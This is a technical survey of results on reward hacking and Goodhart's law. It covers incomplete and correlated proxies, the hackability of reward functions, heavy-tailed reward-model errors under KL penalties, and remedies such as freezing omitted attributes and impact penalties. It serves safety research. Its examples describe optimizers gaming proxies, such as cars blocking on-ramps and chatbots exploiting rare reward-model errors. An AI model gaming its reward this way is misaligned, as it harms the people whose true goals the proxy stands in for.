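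The loss from a given error depends on the shape of the frontier. Let true utility be 2a + b, where neither a nor b can fall below zero. The table (calculated for this report) compares a quarter disk of radius 10 (a² + b² ≤ 100) with a triangle (a + b ≤ 10).

| Proxy | Final true utility, quarter disk | Final true utility, triangle |
|---|---|---|
| 2a + b (correct) | 22.4 | 20 |
| 1.1a + b | 21.5 | 20 |
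| 0.9a + b | 20.8 | 10 |
| a + 2b | 17.9 | 10 |
| 0.1a + b | 11.9 | 10 |

On the curved frontier, a small change in the weights moves the outcome slightly. On the straight one, an error in the weights has no effect until the proxy gives b more weight than a. The optimizer then puts everything into b, which halves the utility. Armstrong's remark about rounded boundaries therefore holds for moderately wrong weights.

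The curved frontier also includes the point a = 0, b = 10, where utility is only 10. No weighted sum with positive weights has its maximum exactly there, but the proxy b + a²/40 does. This proxy increases in both attributes, but the first units of a add so little that giving up any b for them lowers the proxy.

The following guarantee for weighted sums is again the report's own. If no attribute can go below zero and every proxy weight is within 10% of the correct one, the proxy's value in any state is between 0.9 and 1.1 times true utility. Optimizing the proxy therefore achieves at least 0.9/1.1, or about 82%, of the highest feasible utility, whatever the shape of the frontier.

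The frontier also limits how bad the worst tradeoff proxy can be. In both feasible sets above, utility can't end below 10, although it is 0 when both attributes are at their floors. A tradeoff proxy can lead to the worst feasible state only if no other feasible state is at least as high in every attribute or at least as low in every attribute. The 2020 model rules this out, because the state with every attribute at its floor lies below all the others. At the opposite extreme, all attributes can reach their highest values together, so the frontier is a single point and every tradeoff proxy leads to the best state. Cross and colleagues regard both extremes as unnatural.

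### Whether lower floors still cause unlimited loss

Theorem 6.1 assumes a bounded feasible set, so it doesn't directly cover what happens as floors drop. The following comparison is the report's own. True utility is still 2a + b, and the floor of b stays at zero. The exponential budget is 2ᵃ + 2ᵇ ≤ 20 and the linear one is a + b ≤ 10.

| Floor of a | Exponential budget, proxy a + 2b | Exponential budget, proxy b | Linear budget, proxy a + 2b |
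|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.21 | 4.25 | 10 |
| −10 | 9.21 | −15.68 | 0 |
| −100 | 9.21 | −195.68 | −90 |

Under the exponential budget, the best feasible utility is 10.21, so the wrong weights reduce utility by 1 unit wherever the floor is. Lowering a soon reduces the proxy by more than the extra b raises it, so the optimizer stops. This happens whenever the proxy itself satisfies the compactness condition, because its best states then lie in a bounded set and lowering the floors below that set makes no difference. Under the linear budget, the proxy fails the condition, and the loss is unlimited even though the proxy includes everything.

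Including an attribute does not provide this protection if the attribute barely affects the proxy. The proxy b + 0.05/(1 + e⁻ᵃ) increases in a, but a contributes at most 0.05 to it. Under the exponential budget, the optimizer still pushes a to its floor, and true utility ends at the same value as if the proxy omitted a. A designer who adds a small, capped term for safety may gain little from it, so it helps to check how much the proxy drops when each attribute falls a long way.

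### Proxies that agree on almost every state

Cross and colleagues also consider a check that compares the agent's values with human values state by state. Their world has finitely many states, each valued from 0 to 1, and the check limits the share of states on which the two values differ. If people value every state below 1, one wrongly valued state is enough for catastrophe, because the agent can assign the worst state a value of 1 and so prefer it to every other state.

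They illustrate this with an agent that controls two railway switches as two trains approach a junction. People value the four settings at 0.9 if both trains go straight, 0.7 or 0.4 if only one turns, and 0 if both turn and crash. An agent that agrees on the first three values but values the crash at 1 will cause the crash. With 20 switches there would be about a million settings, and a check that allowed even one error among them could let such an agent through.

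A proxy needs more errors to be catastrophic if people consider some states perfect. A catastrophic agent must then undervalue all of these states as well, because otherwise some optimizer could end in one of them. If people assign states at least three different values and 50 of 1,000 states are perfect, a catastrophic proxy needs at least 51 errors.

In the continuous world, however, the check samples states from a probability density and requires that the proxy and the human value function rarely differ by more than a small tolerance. A catastrophic proxy can pass this check whatever the tolerance and the permitted frequency of larger differences. In the proof, the proxy is the human value function with its extremes slightly flattened and a spike added at the worst state that rises to the highest value. If the spike is thin enough, the sample hardly ever hits it, but a powerful enough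 optimizer ends up at its tip. Always testing the worst state would rule out total catastrophe, but a spike right beside it could lead the optimizer to a state almost as bad.

A guarantee that the two functions differ by at most α at every state would be much stronger. The optimizer would then end at a state whose human value is within 2α of the highest, by an argument similar to the one for the weights. But testing a sample of states can't give this guarantee without further assumptions about how the functions behave between those states.

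All these results concern whether a catastrophic proxy can exist. Cross and colleagues point out that the results do not show how likely training is to produce one. They call the function with the spike "not particularly natural" and expect the most natural proxies that pass a strong check to be well aligned with human values. Even so, they favor designs that limit optimization, such as quantilizers, over relying on checks before deployment.

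Estimating the likelihood requires a prior, which assigns a probability to each value function that training could produce. A simplicity prior is an obvious candidate, because there is some evidence that machine learning favors simple functions. It gives more probability to functions with shorter programs, but the length of a program depends on the programming language. The spiked function may take a single command in one language and a very long program in another. The choice of language can therefore make the probability of catastrophe as high or as low as one likes, so the prior can't give a usable estimate until somebody shows which language fits the training process.

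The result about weights seems the more practical worry, because mistaking 2a + b for a + 2b is an ordinary error that can matter even without a contrived function.

### Correlated proxies and the source of the correlation

A correlated proxy may contain nothing the person values. The first theorem still covers such proxies because its proof doesn't use true utility. Neth suggests that correlations disappear under optimization because omitted attributes fall to their floors, though the model would need probabilities to represent the correlation itself.

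Even a perfect correlation can mislead, as an example constructed for this report shows. Five university departments have budgets of 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64. Significance x and publication count y together cost 2ˣ + 2ʸ, and each department splits its budget equally between them. Both attributes are then 1 in the poorest department, 2 in the next, and so on up to 5, so their correlation is exactly 1. If the department with a budget of 16 then maximizes its publication count, y rises from 3 to 3.91 and x falls from 3 to 0. The correlation arose because richer departments had more of both, and it gave no information about what happens when one department moves resources from x to y.

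*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) studies reinforcement learning, in which a system learns a policy, a rule for choosing actions, from numerical rewards. The paper represents ordinary conditions with a base policy, such as typical human driving. A proxy is r-correlated if it has a positive correlation r with the true reward over the situations and actions that occur under the base policy. It is hackable if some policy that maximizes the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy does.

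In their traffic simulator, a few autonomous cars drive among human drivers. The true reward is minus the total commuting time, and the proxy is average speed. Under normal driving, higher speeds correlate with shorter commutes. But a policy trained on speed alone makes the autonomous cars block the on-ramps, so traffic on the highway flows freely while the cars on the ramps wait indefinitely.

### How far a correlation can be trusted

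The main theorem of Laidlaw and colleagues gives a lower bound on the change in true reward when a new policy replaces the base policy:

true gain ≥ (1/r) × (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × D))

Both gains are in standard deviations under the base policy. D is the chi-squared divergence, which measures how far the new policy's behavior departs from the base policy's. Each combination of situation and action has a ratio, its frequency under the new policy divided by its frequency under the base policy. D is the average of these ratios over the new policy's behavior, minus 1. A policy that keeps half of the base policy's behavior and does it twice as often has a D of 1, and one that keeps a tenth and does it ten times as often has a D of 9.

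The proof subtracts r times the true reward from the proxy, with both rewards standardized. Under the base policy, the remainder has mean zero and variance 1 − r². By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, changing the policy can raise the remainder's mean by at most its standard deviation times √D. The proxy gain minus r times the true gain therefore can't exceed √((1 − r²) × D), and rearranging gives the bound.

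The table, calculated for this report, applies the bound to one-off choices with a correlation of 0.8. The new policy keeps only the part of the base policy's behavior that scores highest on the proxy, and proxy scores are normally distributed. The last column shows the expected gain if the proxy and the true reward are jointly normal.

| Part kept | D | Proxy gain | Guaranteed true gain | True gain if jointly normal |
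|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best half | 1 | 0.80 | 0.25 | 0.64 |
| Best fifth | 4 | 1.40 | 0.25 | 1.12 |
| Best tenth | 9 | 1.75 | −0.06 | 1.40 |
| Best hundredth | 99 | 2.67 | −4.13 | 2.13 |

The guarantee of any improvement disappears somewhere between the best fifth and the best tenth. A negative bound means only that the correlation alone can't rule out harm. In the jointly normal case the true reward keeps rising, but heavy-tailed errors are one way the results can be worse than those in the last column.

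The bound doesn't apply to a policy that does something the base policy never does, since the correlation provides no information about such behavior. An optimizer in the 2020 model that drives attributes to their floors may well reach states that ordinary behavior never does. A high correlation at the start is therefore compatible with an unlimited loss at the end.

The theorem suggests maximizing the proxy minus a penalty proportional to the square root of D, and the penalty should be larger when the correlation is weaker. Keeping the base policy gives a bound of zero, so a policy that truly maximizes the bound can't be worse than the base policy. But it may be no better. Laidlaw and colleagues construct cases where the bound never rises above zero even though another policy would improve both rewards.

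They tested the penalty in five environments. In the pandemic simulator, the policy sets the level of restrictions. In the glucose simulator, it gives insulin to diabetic patients, and the proxy emphasizes the cost of the insulin over the patients' health. For the chatbot, the proxy is a small model of human preferences, and a larger model stands in for the true reward. In the tomato-watering game, the proxy also rewards a robot for standing where all the plants merely look watered. The table gives the median true reward over five training runs (higher is better), with traffic and glucose in thousands.

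| Environment | Base policy | Proxy alone | Proxy with penalty | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 | not tested |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

In every case, optimizing the proxy alone did worse than the base policy, and optimizing it with the penalty did better than the base policy. These results use the penalty strength that gave the highest true reward, but a designer couldn't select that strength without observing the true reward.

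The pandemic proxy omits the political cost of restrictions, so it is a subset proxy as well as a correlated one. In the pandemic simulator, the penalty achieved only about 11% of the improvement from training on the true reward, compared with about 85% in the traffic and glucose simulators. This is only one simulator, but the difference is expected, because staying close to ordinary behavior can prevent an omitted attribute from collapsing but gives the optimizer no reason to improve it.

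What the penalty compares also matters. Chatbot developers usually penalize differences in action choices, measured by KL divergence. For single responses, this covers the same behavior as D, although D penalizes rare behavior more heavily. In longer tasks, small differences in each action can add up. One glucose policy gave only slightly less insulin each time than the base policy, yet patients' glucose moved far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that almost none of the penalties that compare only action choices can guarantee a lower bound on the true gain in general. In the glucose and pandemic simulators, policies trained with such penalties earned roughly the same true reward as the base policy.

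### Training against the worst correlated reward

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, train a policy to do as well as possible under the worst true reward that has correlation r with the proxy. In standard deviations, they find that the worst possible true gain is

r × proxy gain − √(1 − r²) × √(D − proxy gain²).

This is the exact worst case, so it is never lower than Laidlaw and colleagues' bound. For the policy that keeps the best half, it raises the guaranteed gain from 0.25 to 0.28. But both formulas are positive for exactly the same policies, those whose proxy gain exceeds √((1 − r²) × D), so the newer formula doesn't show any additional policy to be safe. This comparison is the report's own.

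In experiments on the same five environments, Liu and colleagues' policies had better worst-case results than policies trained with the earlier penalty and remained competitive on the true reward. The earlier method did worse partly because the neural network it uses to estimate D had received too little training, so some policies still entered situations that the base policy never reaches. Training that network for longer reduced the problem.

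Liu and colleagues know of no principled way to choose the correlation r, so they tried several values and kept the one with the best worst-case result. The chosen values ranged from 0.3 in traffic to 0.9 in glucose. The proxy gain can never exceed the square root of D, and guaranteeing an improvement takes 44% of that maximum when r is 0.9 but 95% when r is 0.3.

They also tested a version that assumes the true reward is a weighted sum of known features. It shows which weights would do the most damage, so a designer can see where the proxy needs revision. It performed best when the worst-case reward used only the features in the proxy. Its performance declined when the evaluation added features of the true reward that were missing during training, while the version without this assumption lost little.

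## Checking the conclusion when outcomes are uncertain or decisions are sequential

In the 2020 model, the optimizer chooses a state and gets it. Most AI systems instead follow a policy whose results depend partly on chance, and they have to learn what their actions do. Chance alone changes little. Suppose the optimizer can choose any lottery over the feasible states and maximizes the average value of the proxy. That average is highest only if every state the lottery can produce maximizes the proxy, and in each of those states the omitted attributes are at their floors. (This argument is the report's own.)

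The conclusion is less certain to hold if only some lotteries are available, or if the proxy is flawed in some way other than leaving something out. Several theorems cover such cases. Some guarantee that true utility falls short of the best outcome, others that it returns to its starting point, and a few that it falls without limit.

### Whether a higher proxy score can mean a worse policy

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) uses the standard model of reinforcement learning, the Markov decision process. At each step the system takes an action in its current state, which earns a reward and leads to a next state with fixed probabilities. The value of a policy is its average total reward, with later rewards discounted. Two reward functions are *hackable* if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders, and *unhackable* otherwise. If a proxy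 is unhackable with respect to the true reward, switching to a policy that scores higher on the proxy never lowers the true value.

Their example is a robot that may clean any combination of three rooms. The table gives the rewards for the attic, bedroom and kitchen, in that order.

| True reward | Proxy | Hackable? | Pair ranked in opposite orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | No | |
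| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | Yes | Attic alone; bedroom and kitchen |
| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1, 1, 1 | No | |
| 1, 1.5, 3 | 1, 1, 1 | Yes | Attic and bedroom; kitchen alone |

The first row is a subset proxy that seems safe, but it stops being unhackable if the robot can act at random. Suppose one policy cleans only the attic, with probability 0.6, and another cleans the attic with probability 0.5 and the kitchen always. The proxy ranks the first policy higher (0.6 against 0.5), while its true value is lower (0.6 against 1.5). (The two policies are this report's own.)

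Skalse and colleagues prove in Theorem 1 that this happens in general. If the available policies contain an open set, two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank all the policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same value. The policies contain an open set if, around some policy, every small enough change in the action probabilities gives another available policy.

The theorem holds because a policy's value is linear in its visit counts (how often it takes each action in each state, with later visits counting for less). Each reward function therefore has one direction in which value rises fastest. Unless the true and proxy rewards share that direction, some small change in the visit counts raises one value and lowers the other. This remains true among policies that score close to the proxy's maximum, because their visit counts also contain an open set, which leaves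 room for such a change.

The guaranteed harm is slight, because the theorem doesn't establish how large the reversal is or whether an optimizer would ever meet the two policies. In another example made up for this report, the true rewards are 1, 1, 1 and the proxy's are 3, 1, 1. The pair is hackable, yet full optimization loses no true reward. The best policy under both is to clean every room, since the robot has no shared budget that would force it to give up one room for another. Skalse and colleagues call hackability "far from a guarantee of hacking". They note that their definition also counts policies with a low proxy score and a high true value, such as solving climate change while learning to wash dishes, even though an optimizer is unlikely to find them.

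They also describe the 2020 result as limited to settings with decreasing marginal utility and increasing opportunity cost. That description fits Proposition 1 better than the main theorem, which needs only compactness. Their own theorem covers more environments but has a much weaker conclusion.

### Finite sets of policies

If there are only finitely many policies, useful unhackable proxies usually exist. As the true reward is gradually changed into its opposite, any two policies must tie before their ranking reverses. The reward function at the first tie can serve as the proxy, because it ranks policies as the true reward does, except that it treats some as equal.

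*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects the original statement of this result, Theorem 2 of Skalse and colleagues, by requiring that the policies' visit counts not all lie on one line. If they do, the first tie makes all the policies tie, and the proxy can't distinguish any of them. In the simplest case, there are two policies, one truly better than the other. A proxy can rank them correctly, rank them in reverse or make them equal, and none of these is an unhackable proxy that distinguishes the policies and differs from the true ranking.

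The corrected theorem is of limited help to a designer because finding such a proxy this way requires knowing the true reward. Optimizing an unhackable proxy can also yield less true reward than the best policy would. The robot with the proxy 1, 1, 0 may leave the kitchen dirty and earn 1 unit less than the best policy. If it was already cleaning all three rooms, it could stop cleaning the kitchen without changing its proxy score.

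### The right reward with a wrong model of the world

A system that learns may also be wrong about the effects of its actions. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* keeps the reward fixed and compares two transition models, which give the probability of each next state. A pair of models is exploitable if they rank two policies in opposite orders. On any policy set that contains an open set, every pair is exploitable unless the two models rank all policies identically or one of them ranks all policies equally.

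The earlier proof doesn't carry over, because value isn't linear in the transition probabilities. But value is a ratio of polynomials in the policy's action probabilities. If the direction of steepest improvement differs between the models at some policy in the open set, some small change to that policy raises value under one model and lowers it under the other. If the directions agree throughout the open set, they agree at every policy, because these functions are smooth. The same argument proves the theorem about reward functions.

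The existence theorem has no counterpart for finite sets of policies. In the counterexample, every transition model ranks the three policies in the same order, so an error in the model cannot change which policy appears best.

The more practical result concerns how far ahead a system can safely plan. Let rewards lie between 0 and 1 per step, and let δ be the largest difference between the probabilities that the two models give to any set of next states. The models cannot disagree about two policies by more than ε each, in opposite directions, as long as the effective horizon (10 steps for a discount factor of 0.9, 100 for 0.99) is at most

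½ × (1 + ε + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)).

If ε is 1, the highest reward for a single step, the safe horizon is 11 steps when δ is 1% and 101 steps when δ is 0.01%. Planning about ten times as far thus requires a model about 100 times as accurate. Within the safe horizon, the policy that looks best under the wrong model is at most 2ε worse than the truly best one. The figures and this bound are the report's own, and the bound follows from the proof, in which the models' estimates of any one policy differ by at most ε. A small enough error in the model therefore causes a limited loss, unlike the omission of an attribute in the 2020 model.

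### Rare errors under a penalty for leaving the base policy

When developers train a chatbot on a learned reward model, they penalize KL divergence, which averages the logarithms of the frequency ratios used in Laidlaw and colleagues' D. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) treats the proxy reward as true utility plus an error, and shows that the effect of the penalty depends on how quickly the probability of very large errors shrinks. The error has a heavy tail if this probability shrinks more slowly than every exponential function, and a light tail otherwise.

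If the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the base policy, there are policies with an arbitrarily high average proxy reward and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the base policy. To construct one, we choose a high threshold t, raise the probability of rewards above it to c/t for some constant c, and scale down all other probabilities proportionally. The average rises by roughly c or more. If q is the original probability of exceeding t, the KL divergence is about (c/t) × log(c/(tq)). With a heavy tail, −log q grows more slowly than t, so the divergence tends to zero as t increases.

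The table, calculated for this report, applies the construction to two errors. One exceeds t with probability 1/t³ (a heavy tail) and the other with probability e⁻ᵗ (a light tail). In every row, the new policy raises the average error by 10.

| Threshold t | KL divergence, heavy tail | D, heavy tail | KL divergence, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.68 | 4,535 | 9.67 |
| 1,000 | 0.098 | 44,500 | 9.94 |
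| 10,000 | 0.013 | 444,500 | 9.99 |

In the last row, the heavy-tailed policy produces an extreme error in about one response out of 1,500 and otherwise behaves like the base policy. With the light tail, no policy can raise the average error by 10 with a KL divergence below 7.60. D rises steeply, so a cap on D would prevent a policy from exploiting rare extreme errors here, provided that the error has a finite standard deviation.

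If utility is light-tailed and the KL divergence vanishes, average utility can't end above the base policy's level. The proxy reward can rise without limit while people gain nothing, which Kwa and colleagues call catastrophic Goodhart. They don't claim that training must find such a policy. Other policies may also score well under the penalty, and the result depends on how training proceeds. A bounded or light-tailed reward rules the problem out, but bounding a stock-trading system's reward, for instance, would make it ignore very large gains and losses.

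The harm can be much worse if utility has a heavy lower tail, as in the following extension made for this report. Suppose every response with an error of x has a utility of −x/2, and therefore a proxy reward of x/2. The policy in the last row of the table then gains 5 units of proxy reward and loses 5 units of utility. Repeating the construction with larger increases makes average utility arbitrarily low, while the KL divergence still tends to zero.

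If the errors are light-tailed and independent of utility, and utility has no upper limit, average utility under the best policy grows without limit as the penalty weakens. The best policy multiplies the probability of each response by an exponential function of its proxy reward. Because the proxy reward is the sum of utility and error, this function splits into one factor that depends only on utility and another that depends only on error. Utility and error are independent, so the policy selects for utility as strongly as it would without error, provided that the tails are light enough for a best policy to exist.

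Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models to see which case applies in practice. The larger model's scores for 16,000 sequences from a chatbot looked roughly normal, and therefore light-tailed, while its scores for random text were harder to classify. They also searched for extreme inputs and found little. Using the best one 1% of the time would raise the average reward by less than 0.03 and produce a KL divergence of 13.35. This suggests that the two models have light-tailed errors, but the search covered only a small part of the possible inputs. The assumption that error and utility are independent is more doubtful. Other researchers have seen true performance fall when they optimized against small reward models, which Kwa and colleagues attribute to dependence between the two.

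### Selecting the highest scores

A simpler way to model optimization is to keep only the cases whose proxy score exceeds a threshold and then raise the threshold. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) uses this model, again with the proxy equal to the goal plus an error, and distinguishes four results.

| Form of Goodhart's law | Correlation of proxy and goal above the threshold | Average goal |
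|---|---|---|
| None | Stays positive | Rises to its maximum |
| Benign | Tends to zero | Rises to its maximum |
| Weak | Not specified | Stays below some level short of its maximum |
| Strong | Not specified | Falls to its minimum |

In the benign case, the goal and the error are jointly normal. The average goal among cases with a proxy score above a threshold m is then roughly m times the covariance of goal and proxy, divided by the variance of the proxy. This average rises with m if the goal and the proxy are positively correlated across all cases, so Majka and El-Mhamdi's assumption that the goal varies more than the error is stronger than necessary. The correlation among cases above the threshold still tends to zero as m rises, because those cases all have nearly the same proxy score. A falling correlation among the best scorers therefore does not prove that further selection does harm.

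The weak form appears in an earlier paper, El-Mhamdi and Hoang's *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024), which considers a goal spread evenly between 0 and 1 and an independent, exponentially distributed error. Once the score threshold is above 1, raising it further does not change the goal's distribution among the selected cases. If the average error is 0.5, the goal's average value rises from 0.5 to about 0.66 and stays there (by this report's calculation). Kwa and colleagues prove that if the error is independent but has a much heavier tail than the goal, the goal's average value returns to its starting level, because extreme scores then come almost entirely from extreme errors, which are unrelated to the goal.

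The two papers on Goodhart's law use "strong" differently. El-Mhamdi and Hoang use it when the correlation among the top scores turns negative, which can happen even if people end up no worse off than at the start. Majka and El-Mhamdi use it only when the goal falls to its minimum.

Majka and El-Mhamdi's example of the strong form makes the error depend on the goal. The goal has an exponential distribution with an average of 1 and a minimum of 0, and errors tend to be larger when the goal is lower. In the simplest version (worked out for this report), the average goal is 0.1 among cases with an error above 10 and 0.01 among those with an error above 100. Selecting high proxy scores means selecting large errors, and therefore low goals. They also find that a lighter-tailed error makes the goal fall faster in this family of examples, because an error of a given size then requires an even lower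 goal. The goal falls all the way to its minimum, but the average loss is never more than 1 unit.

The loss can be unlimited only if the goal has no minimum. El-Mhamdi and Hoang give a case in which the average goal falls to minus infinity, even though the error has mean zero and the same variance at every level of the goal. The error has its heaviest tail where the goal is lowest, so the most extreme scores come from the worst cases. This resembles the 2020 result, but the mechanism differs because no resources move from one attribute to another.

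Independence between error and utility matters even when errors are light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues consider a utility with a standard normal distribution and an error that is zero unless utility lies between −1 and 1, where it is normal with a variance of 4. They state that average utility tends to 0 as the threshold rises. By this report's calculation, it tends to 1, because within that range utilities near 1 require the smallest error to pass the threshold. Their point still holds, since average utility stays bounded, whereas it would grow without limit if the error were independent.

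### Too little information about what people want

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) ask how much a designer must tell a capable agent to make it safe. The designer fixes a proxy objective, which may rank outcomes in any way, before the agent learns about its environment. The agent then finds the policy that scores best on the proxy. True reward always lies between −1 and 1.

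The definition of catastrophe uses two baselines. The first is the best average reward from a policy chosen without any information about the environment or the designer's wishes. For example, a robot controlled by an untrained neural network would fall over and lie still, which is useless but harmless. The second is the average reward when a capable agent optimizes a reward function chosen without such information. It is usually much lower, because the agent rearranges the world to suit an arbitrary goal. Performance is catastrophic if it falls below a chosen threshold between the two baselines.

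The main theorem gives a minimum number of bits of information about the true reward that the proxy must contain to keep average performance at or above the threshold:

bits ≥ (1/p) × K.

Here p is the highest probability, averaged over possible environments, with which a capable agent could bring about any particular outcome. K is the KL divergence between two coin flips, one whose probability of heads is the threshold and one whose probability of heads is the lower baseline plus half a standard deviation. The theorem assumes that rewards are independent across outcomes and unrelated to what is attainable.

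The formula is easier to understand in a simplified case where all outcomes are divided into 1/p groups and only one group will turn out to be attainable. The designer doesn't know which group that will be, and the agent will choose the outcome in it that the proxy ranks highest. The proxy must therefore tend to rank a good outcome first in every group, which takes separate information for each group.

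Marklund and colleagues conclude that the required information would be prohibitive, perhaps millions or billions of terabytes for a coding agent. This estimate depends heavily on the values assumed. With a threshold of 0.5, 0.01 for the second coin and p equal to one in a billion, the formula gives about 2.3 billion bits, or 290 megabytes (calculated for this report). That would be a large but feasible dataset, though meeting the minimum doesn't make a proxy safe. The requirement reaches terabytes for each group only if good outcomes are extremely rare among all conceivable ones.

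The assumption that rewards are independent also matters, because it prevents the agent from learning about one outcome from another. A second theorem groups similar outcomes into cells, with equal rewards within each cell, and p becomes the probability of reaching a cell. Marklund and colleagues argue that p would remain tiny, assuming that similar outcomes are either all attainable or all unattainable. A tiny p is plausible for narrow cells, but for a broad cell such as "the power grid keeps running", p could be close to 1, and the multiplier would have almost no effect.

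An agent that knows nothing about its environment can't do much harm, but knowledge lets it reach the extreme outcomes that a faulty proxy favors. Still, a third theorem shows that, however few bits the designer provides, optimizing some proxy within a suitable limit does better than the best uninformed policy. The theorem uses a KL penalty as the limit, and Marklund and colleagues also mention stopping training early. The theorem requires that some of the best uninformed policies may turn out better than others, and it doesn't identify the right proxy or limit.

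Low floors and capability have similar effects, because both determine how bad the reachable outcomes are. But the 2020 optimizer always maximizes the proxy fully, whereas the 2026 agent's knowledge of its environment can vary. The 2026 theorems have no budget or counterpart to compactness, and their bounded reward rules out an unlimited loss. They also concern an average over possible rewards and environments, so a designer with little information might avoid a bad outcome by luck, which the 2020 theorem rules out when the floor is low enough.

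### How much harm each result guarantees

The table runs roughly from the mildest result to the most severe, ending with the 2020 theorem for comparison.

| Result | Setting | Assumption about the proxy | Guaranteed harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majka and El-Mhamdi, normal case | Selection of high scores | Jointly normal with the goal and positively correlated | None; the goal rises without limit |
| Skalse and colleagues | Sequential decisions, policies that can vary continuously | Ranks policies differently from the true reward; neither is constant | Some policy scores higher than another but is worse; the gap may be tiny |
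| *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* | The same, with the correct reward | Relies on a transition model that ranks policies wrongly | The same |
| El-Mhamdi and Hoang, exponential error | Selection of high scores, bounded goal | Independent error | The goal stops short of its maximum |
| Kwa and colleagues | KL penalty, light-tailed utility | Heavy-tailed error | Some policies with unlimited proxy reward are no better than the base policy |
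| Kwa and colleagues | Selection of high scores | Independent error, with a much heavier tail than utility | Average utility returns to its starting level |
| Marklund and colleagues | Capable agent, bounded reward, independent outcomes | Contains too little information about the true reward | Average reward falls below a threshold no higher than the best uninformed policy's |
| Majka and El-Mhamdi, dependent case | Selection of high scores, goal of at least 0 | Heavy-tailed error that is larger when the goal is lower | The goal falls to its minimum |
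| El-Mhamdi and Hoang, dependent case | Selection of high scores, goal with no minimum | Error with the heaviest tail where the goal is lowest | The goal falls without limit |
| Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell | Certain outcomes, shared budget, compactness | Omits an attribute | Utility falls to any chosen level or below, if the omitted attribute's floor is low enough |

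## Repairing the objective: freezing omitted attributes and updating the proxy

Optimizing an incomplete proxy does harm by drawing resources away from the attributes the proxy omits. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell examine two ways to prevent this: holding the omitted attributes constant while the optimizer works, and letting the human replace the proxy as the state of the world changes. They assume that the compactness condition holds, that U is concave and C convex (the graph of C bends upwards or runs straight), and that both functions are smooth, though some of their results need fewer assumptions.

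### Freezing the omitted attributes

Suppose every omitted attribute keeps its starting value. The designer substitutes those values into U and uses the resulting function of the measured attributes as the proxy. By Proposition 2, the proxy equals true utility in every state the optimizer can reach, so any gain in the proxy is an equal gain in utility.

One NeurIPS reviewer of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's paper called this more a definition than a theorem, but the result holds without assumptions about compactness or curvature and doesn't depend on the floors. The table (calculated for this report) applies it to the happiness-and-beauty example, with x as the proxy and floors at zero. The highest feasible utility in this example is 6.64.

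| Start (x, y) | Utility at the start | Final utility, y free to fall | Final utility, y frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 2) | 4 | 4.25 | 6 |
| (3, 3) | 6 | 4.25 | 6.58 |
| (2, 4) | 6 | 4.25 | 6 |

A lower floor for beauty would reduce the figures in the third column but not those in the fourth.

The last row shows the drawback of freezing. At (2, 4) the budget is already used up, so x can't rise unless y falls, and the optimizer can do nothing. The same happens to the recommender that starts with plenty of diversity and well-being. If both are frozen, its utility stays at 16, although 20 is possible. Freezing helps only if some resources are idle or badly divided among the measured attributes.

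Freezing also doesn't protect against wrong weights. Suppose the recommender is at its best state, with 5 units of each attribute, and diversity and well-being are frozen. If the proxy counts revenue double, the optimizer moves to 6.32 units of revenue and 3.16 of engagement quality, and true utility drops from 20 to 19.49. Proposition 2 avoids this because its proxy uses the correct weights from U.

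Keeping the omitted attributes constant is difficult, according to Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, because they are presumably numerous and unknown. Still, it requires less than specifying a complete objective. To hold community well-being constant, a designer must be able to detect changes in it, but doesn't have to decide how much ad revenue a unit of it is worth.

### The growing tree

Another NeurIPS reviewer objected that freezing may be a bad idea even where it is easy. For example, if a growing tree's height is not in the proxy, the optimizer has to keep cutting the tree to hold its height constant. The reviewer concluded that the remedy suits only a static environment, where the optimizer causes all change. The reviewer thought the rebuttal had not really addressed this and left the score unchanged.

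The objection is sound. Suppose the tree adds 1 unit of utility each year if left to grow, and an optimizer that freezes the tree and tends the rest of the garden adds 3 units once. After more than three years, an untended garden would be better than the frozen one. Proposition 2 still holds, since the frozen garden is better than it was at the start, but the right comparison is now with the untended garden.

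According to *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026), research on side effects typically penalizes departures from a baseline, often a scenario where the agent takes no action. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* (2025) uses a *stepwise inaction* baseline, which compares each action with doing nothing at that step. Doing nothing then incurs no penalty, so the agent has no reason to cut the tree. The penalty also counts only changes for the worse.

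A version of Proposition 2 still holds with this baseline, by an argument that is this report's own. Suppose the omitted attributes change exactly as they would have without the optimizer, and the proxy always uses their current values. Then, at any moment, the optimizer has raised utility by exactly as much as it has raised the proxy, compared with what each would have been without it.

The baseline still has to be applied to attributes that nobody has listed. *Attainable utility preservation*, an earlier method, addresses this problem indirectly. The designer supplies a set of auxiliary goals and penalizes the agent for any action that changes how well it could pursue them, compared with a baseline action. The hope is that an action with large effects on many auxiliary goals is also likely to have a large effect on the true goal. According to *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025), such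 impact measures work only in fairly simple environments, such as grid worlds, because they require the agent's surroundings to be observable.

In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati (2026) try to overcome this limit by replacing the auxiliary goals with scores from a group of overseers, which can be smaller language models or simple rules. For each overseer, they take the difference between its score for an action and its score for the baseline action. The action's penalty is the sum of these differences. The agent picks the action that maximizes its own score minus λ times the penalty.

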